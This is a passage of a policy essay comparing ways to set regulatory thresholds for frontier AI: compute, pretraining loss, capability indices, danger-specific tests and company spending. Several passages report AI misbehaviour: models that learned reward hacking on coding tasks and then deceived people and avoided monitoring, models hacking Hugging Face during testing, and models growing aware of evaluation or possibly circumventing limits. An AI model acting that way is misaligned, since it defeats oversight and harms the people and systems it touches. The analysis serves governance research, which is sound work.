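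Suppose, as a simplified example, that a pollution limit is set at the average emissions of the cleanest 12 per cent of kilns. If 100 kilns emit 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100 units, the cleanest 12 average 6.5 units, so the limit is 6.5. If the six cleanest kilns move to another category, 94 remain, and the cleanest 12 per cent are the 11 that emit between 7 and 17 units. Their average is 12, so the limit almost doubles although no kiln has changed its emissions.

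An AI law could have the same problem if officials decided that a company's largest model was not general-purpose, or that a model available only in China did not count. The law should define the reference group before anyone calculates the limit, and officials should recalculate the limit when they change the definition, although recalculating makes it less predictable. Missing data can also weaken a limit, since the air pollution statute counts only plants for which the agency has emissions information.

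The comparison with air pollution has limits. More than 200,000 boilers had to comply with two of the rules in the 2016 case, but the models Epoch AI lists above 10^25 FLOP came from only 12 developers. The best 12 per cent of those developers would be one or two companies, so one exceptional training run could easily distort the reference point. The rule for small categories, which averages the best five, would suit AI better. Inspectors can also measure a boiler's emissions, but they have no comparable way to measure a training run that ended last year.

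### Targets based on the best product

Japan's Top Runner programme, which began in 1999, sets energy-efficiency targets for appliances and cars. Officials base each category's target on the most efficient product on sale, allow for expected technical progress, and give manufacturers several years to meet it. The target applies to the sales-weighted average efficiency of everything a manufacturer sells in the category, so a company can keep selling some inefficient models if it sells enough efficient ones.

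Japan's economy ministry reported that air conditioners became about 68 per cent more efficient between 1997 and 2004, close to the 66 per cent it had expected. Refrigerators improved by 55 per cent between 1998 and 2004, against an expected 30 per cent. The refrigerator figure is somewhat doubtful, because Japan revised its test in 2006 after people found that refrigerators used far more electricity at home than they were rated to use. Manufacturers had met the target on a test that had become a poor guide to real use.

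Officials can leave a product out of the reference if it depends on unusual technology and has a small share of the market. They excluded hybrid cars, for example, when they set fuel-economy targets for 2015. This keeps a single exceptional product from setting the target, much as using the third-largest training run keeps a single outlier from setting a compute limit. It also gives manufacturers a reason to argue that any very efficient competitor is a special case.

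Top Runner and a frontier-relative compute limit create opposite incentives. Under Top Runner, when one manufacturer sells a much better refrigerator, every manufacturer's next target becomes harder to meet, including its own. A company might hold back an improvement until after officials have set the target, or release it early to cause trouble for slower competitors. Appliance makers would also dispute a rival's exaggerated claims. Under a frontier-relative compute limit, when an AI developer trains a much larger model, its smaller competitors face looser requirements. They would welcome an exaggerated claim about the model, so regulators can't rely on them to expose an inflated reference point.

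Top Runner also has years between setting a target and enforcing it, which gives officials time to notice an error. But a compute limit with a five-year delay would be useless for identifying the leading models, because if compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the largest runs would use almost a hundred times as much by then.

### When a rival government supplies the reference

Representative Moolenaar's rolling technical threshold depends on the best chip China can make in quantity, so China's government would have some control over the reference point.

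Suppose the limit is set 20 per cent above the TPP of China's best chip, which is really 8,000. The limit should be 9,600. If China convinced American officials that it could mass-produce a chip with a TPP of 14,000, the limit would rise to 16,800, high enough to allow the H200, which has a TPP of 15,832. A prototype that factories can't make in volume, or a chip that depends on foreign parts, might create that impression.

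China could also gain by understating its progress. If American officials believed China's best chip had a TPP of 5,000, they would set the limit at 6,000. Chinese chipmakers would face less foreign competition at home, and Washington might conclude its controls were working better than they were. China's restrictions on H200 imports in 2026 suggest that it does not always want better American chips, so officials can't assume its claims are exaggerated and discount them.

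American exporters have a more consistent interest in high estimates of China's abilities, because higher estimates allow them to sell better chips. In 1999, officials setting computer export limits already relied on companies' forecasts of their own products. Under a rolling threshold, companies would also give officials information about Chinese products.

The best protection is to base the limit on tests of actual chips instead of announcements. Officials could buy Chinese chips through ordinary dealers, have an independent laboratory test and dismantle them, and estimate production from more than one kind of evidence. TechInsights' analysis of Huawei's 910C, which identified foreign-made components, shows that outsiders can do part of this work. But a laboratory can test only chips already on sale, so the limit would lag behind Chinese progress. Production estimates may also depend on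 secret intelligence that exporters can't examine or challenge.

The two errors also differ in how easily officials can correct them. If they set the limit too low, American companies lose sales until the next annual review, and some customers may not return. If they set it too high, they can lower it the following year, but they can't recall the chips already in Chinese data centres. This is a reason to demand stronger evidence for raising the limit than for leaving it alone, especially when the evidence comes from someone who would benefit from a higher limit.

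## Would measuring capability give a steadier limit?

A limit on measured capability would catch the efficient models that a compute limit misses, but a fixed one would also become outdated, because more models would exceed it every year as AI improved. Developers would also learn only late in training whether the limit covered them. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly discussed pretraining loss as one possible measure. Other researchers combine many tests into a single score, and some policy writers would regulate the company instead of the model.

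### Limits on pretraining loss

A language model reads text as tokens and gives every possible next token a probability. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its loss over a text of *N* tokens is:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is e^loss, which is 2 in this case.

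Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed loss as a shared measure for AI developers in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), and published the company's own figures on 22 November. He wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until people can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. The first milestone might be a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

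He didn't name a figure for the limit, but overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the losses he gave: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. He expects further transformative capabilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70.

Loss has an advantage over compute because better training methods reduce it even when a developer uses no more chips. A company that trained an excellent model with very little compute would exceed a FLOP limit later than its rivals, or never, but a regulator could still detect the model's low loss. Researchers can also use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, as Kaplan acknowledges, so a regulator could get a warning before the later stages of training begin.

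Cotra and Denain examined the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The trend line fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, the sevenfold acceleration mentioned earlier. Lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the older rate but less than five months at the newer one. A regulator who had planned reviews around the older trend would have had very little time to react.

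The cause of the change is unclear. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep part of the line partly reflects a company catching up and may not last. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI trends, worried that the shape might come from OpenAI's method of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

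The flat part of the line is just as much of a problem for a limit on loss. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although its models improved enormously. A limit on loss depends on the assumption that larger pretraining runs are the route to more capable AI. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) had already warned that governments were writing laws on that assumption just as companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use.

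### What loss misses

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December with the company's own loss curve and three objections, the first being that loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. The table uses his figures for four OpenAI models, as oaoage reproduces them, and applies two invented limits, one for models with a loss below 0.90 and one for models that score above 140 on Anthropic's index of overall capability.

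| Model | Loss | Capability score | Covered by the loss limit | Covered by the capability limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | No | No |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | No | Yes |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | No | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Yes | No |

The loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the two models that were better than it.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found a similar effect in a larger sample of 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a public measure of overall capability, from its release date and the loss of the pretrained model it was built on. At a constant loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95 per cent interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that progress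 would have continued under a cap on loss.

A fixed loss limit therefore becomes a worse measure of danger over time. If models at the limit score 150 when regulators set it, models at the same limit would score about 164 two years later. To hold capability constant, regulators would have to tighten the limit every year, as they would with a compute limit. Ivanov isn't sure that his result applies to the leading companies' closed models. The result may also understate the problem, since companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

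That is close to Kaplan's objection that a cap on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to improve a model. A model trained this way can learn to get its reward by cheating. Anthropic found in 2025 that models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to deceive people and avoid monitoring, as the Chinese blogger 极客慢生活 recounts in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (2026). Whether a cap would make this worse depends on how much reinforcement learning companies would do without one, and they already do a great deal.

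Kaplan also objects that developers can change the number by adjusting how they train or test a model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026). A model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on text containing that letter, yet it could be extremely capable.

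In a subtler version, a developer would train its model to give a probability of one in a million to a formatting symbol that makes up 1 per cent of the test text. Each occurrence of the symbol would add 13.8 to the sum. This would raise a loss of 0.70 to about 0.83, hiding ten months of progress at OpenAI's 2026 pace, while leaving the model as good as before at almost everything. Larsen and colleagues think competent auditors could catch obvious tricks by reading the training code and data, and by briefly retraining the model to bring out its full capability. They are less sure that auditors could always say what counts as a trick, for instance when a company changes its training objective for reasons of its own.

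### Comparing losses between companies

Even honest companies would report figures that can't be compared directly. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, pointed out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. This makes each token easier to predict, so the loss per token is lower. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, so that the sum in the formula is 900 for both. If one company divides the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, the first reports a loss of 0.90 and the second 0.69. The second company would appear to have reached the range where Pachocki expects transformative capabilities.

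OpenAI staff replied that it isn't hard to adjust for this, and they seem to be right. A regulator can divide the total loss by the number of characters in the file instead of the number of tokens, and Ivanov made a similar adjustment for his 19 models. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a single test set for all companies. For now, each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the losses fall but not the losses themselves, according to Kaplan.

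Larsen and colleagues are more worried about what happens while a limit holds. Companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them in large runs. If someone stole those methods, or the companies relaxed the limit, capabilities could jump most of the way back to the old trend. They also think that further training may already be enough to turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers, which could then get around the limit.

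They still support the proposal, because a delay is useful even if faster progress follows, and companies could amend a poor first standard. Pachocki had listed several of the difficulties himself, including progress outside pretraining and the problem of comparing companies. Kaplan would rather track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research together. Using several measures addresses the complaint that loss is too narrow, but to turn them into a limit, he would still have to say what happens when they disagree.

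OpenAI's loss broke its trend in 2026, but two indices of overall capability did not break theirs. Researchers at METR hypothesize that the gap arises because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Until someone confirms this, a regulator watching loss would see an emergency in months when one watching the indices would see nothing unusual.

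### Putting many tests on one scale

Lawmakers who want to measure directly what finished models can do can't rely on a single test for long. Understanding AI traces the history of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores 25 per cent. GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent when researchers published the test in 2020. GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93 per cent. A law that covered models above 85 per cent would have singled out GPT-4 in 2023, but later leading models scored too close together for any new cut-off to separate them.

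The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines many tests to avoid this problem. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark (a standard test) has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, it scores 50 per cent. With a slope of 1, a model one unit below the difficulty scores 27 per cent and a model one unit above it scores 73 per cent. The same two-unit gain adds much less further up, raising the score from 95 per cent at three units above the difficulty to 99 per cent at five. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known results, which in the 2025 paper were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

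Two models can then have comparable scores without having been tested on the same benchmark. If an old model and a middle one were both tested on an easy benchmark, and the middle one and a new one were both tested on a hard benchmark, the middle model links the old one to the new one. The method needs enough of these links, so Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. A legal limit based on the index could not be applied to a model that hardly anyone had tested, because the model would have no score.

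For models that have scores, a fixed ECI limit handles efficiency gains well, because a model's score is the same whether its developer used 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP to reach that capability. But a fixed limit still falls behind the leading models. OpenAI's o3 scored 147 in April 2025, and Epoch AI found that the highest score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166. A limit set at o3's score to mark the frontier would by then have been 19 points below the frontier, or more than a year of progress at that rate.

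A limit for leading systems could instead cover every model within 14 points, or about a year, of the best one. With Astra at 166, the limit would start at 152. It would rise as the best model improved and would also cover efficient models, but its drafters would have to decide what to do about dangerous models more than 14 points behind.

### When the scale changes

The index has no natural zero or unit. The formula's predictions stay the same if the same amount is added to every capability and difficulty, or if they are all multiplied by a constant and the slopes are divided by it. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public index uses a different, more readable scale.

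Even on a fixed scale, a model's score can change, because researchers refit all the scores each time they add a test. The newest tests cause the most trouble because few models do well on them at first. Ho and colleagues suspect that the method overestimates the difficulty of these tests. If later results lower the estimated difficulty, models that earned credit for solving a few of the problems may lose some of it. A model could therefore be above a legal limit at its release and below it months later.

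Suppose a new fit adds three points to every score. A fixed limit of 150 would then cover models that had scored between 147 and 150, although none of them had changed. The rule that covers models within 14 points of the best would select the same models as before. But if the new fit stretched all the gaps by 10 per cent, a model 13 points behind would be 14.3 points behind and no longer covered by that rule.

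Epoch AI also revises the method. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains that the new version gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty, but a company whose legal duties begin at a score of 150 would want to know which version applies. Lawmakers could write one version into the law, but that version would then gain no new tests, and within a few years the leading models would score near the maximum on every test in it, as happened with MMLU. So a regulator has to accept either scores that shift or a scale that stops distinguishing the best models.

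The scores' margins of error are also wide compared with the gaps between competitors. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for o3 runs from 145 to 149. Anthropic's own version of the index, which uses hundreds of mostly internal tests, gives o3 a score of 149, though its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. A limit of 148 would therefore cover o3 under Anthropic's score but not under Epoch AI's central estimate.

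A single score also doesn't show what a model is good at. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index, but Lee reports that Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering tests alone. A limit of 165 would cover only Astra on the general index and only Fable on the software tests. For a regulator worried about hacking, the software score may be more relevant, and neither score is much evidence of ability in biology. High scores don't guarantee useful work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard the institute expects of an employee.

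### Tests for specific dangers

A regulator who wants to prevent a particular harm can define the limit by that harm. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy biological or chemical weapons. To test for this, researchers might ask novices to simulate the main steps, some with the model and some without, and compare their success.

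Suppose 10 of 100 novices complete the steps without the model and 30 of 100 complete them with it. The model has tripled the success rate, and that means the same thing whether the model cost $1 million or $1 billion, and whether it leads the field or trails it by three years. Faster chips and better training methods don't make a limit based on this increase obsolete. For a law aimed at danger, such a limit is much better than one based on FLOP, loss or an overall score.

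A capability test can still depend on the frontier if its comparison group is allowed to use older AI models. If 25 of 100 novices succeed with older models and 30 succeed with the new one, a regulator that looked only at the difference would conclude that the new model was nearly harmless. The test should therefore also include a group with no AI help, so that the standard doesn't loosen each time a slightly better model comes out.

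But a result like this comes too late to decide who must run the test. Researchers need a working model, volunteers, and experts to judge the results, and they can't repeat such a trial for every model anyone trains, so the law has to choose which models to test some other way. Some duties also have to start before testing, because a thief can steal an untested model, and a model can do damage during the tests, as OpenAI's models did when they hacked Hugging Face.

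Specific tests also can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. Pachocki doesn't know which capabilities will appear as loss falls further and wrote that "we may not be testing for them today". He also expects models to become more aware of when people are evaluating them, which would make good behaviour in a test less reassuring. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that even ordinary measurement is getting harder for the capabilities that matter to AI research. These are reasons to keep a general measure, even a crude one, as an early warning alongside the specific tests.

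### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argue for rules that apply to large AI developers as companies rather than to individual models. One possible trigger is a company's spending on AI research and development. A regulator would look at how the company manages its risks, including its security and its use of unreleased models.

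Regulating companies by their research budgets avoids much of the trouble with measuring models. A company knows its budget before it trains anything, and the law would cover all its models, including a small one distilled from a larger one. If such a law had applied to OpenAI in July 2026, it could have covered the models that hacked Hugging Face, regardless of how much compute was used to train them. The regulator's list of companies would also be shorter than a list of models, because each large developer trains several.

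California's law uses a company test more narrowly. Its revenue test applies only to developers that have already trained a model above the compute limit, so it can exempt a company from the heavier duties but can't extend them to one that the compute limit missed.

A revenue test could also miss a new laboratory that trains a leading model with $2 billion from investors and no product on sale. A test of research spending, like the $1 billion one in Anthropic's proposal, would catch it. But spending is easier to dispute than revenue, because a company with a large cloud business has to decide how much of a data centre's cost counts as AI research, and it has a reason to choose a low figure.

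A $1 billion limit would also become outdated. Anthropic spent less than half that on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023, and almost ten times as much in a single quarter of 2026. As budgets grow across the industry, companies well behind the leaders will pass the limit too, even if lawmakers index it for inflation.

If the same limit is meant to mark a level of danger, it becomes too high over time, because cheaper chips and better methods reduce the cost of a given capability. If all development costs fell at the rate estimated earlier for computing, work that cost $1 billion would cost about $50 million two years later. Salaries and failed experiments probably don't get cheaper that fast, but even a company that spent $300 million would be well below the limit.

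A small developer that reproduced a dangerous capability this way would escape a spending test, and a revenue test too if it gave the model away. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach works best while only rich companies can reach the most dangerous capabilities. How long that lasts depends on how fast methods improve and how freely leading developers let others learn from their models.
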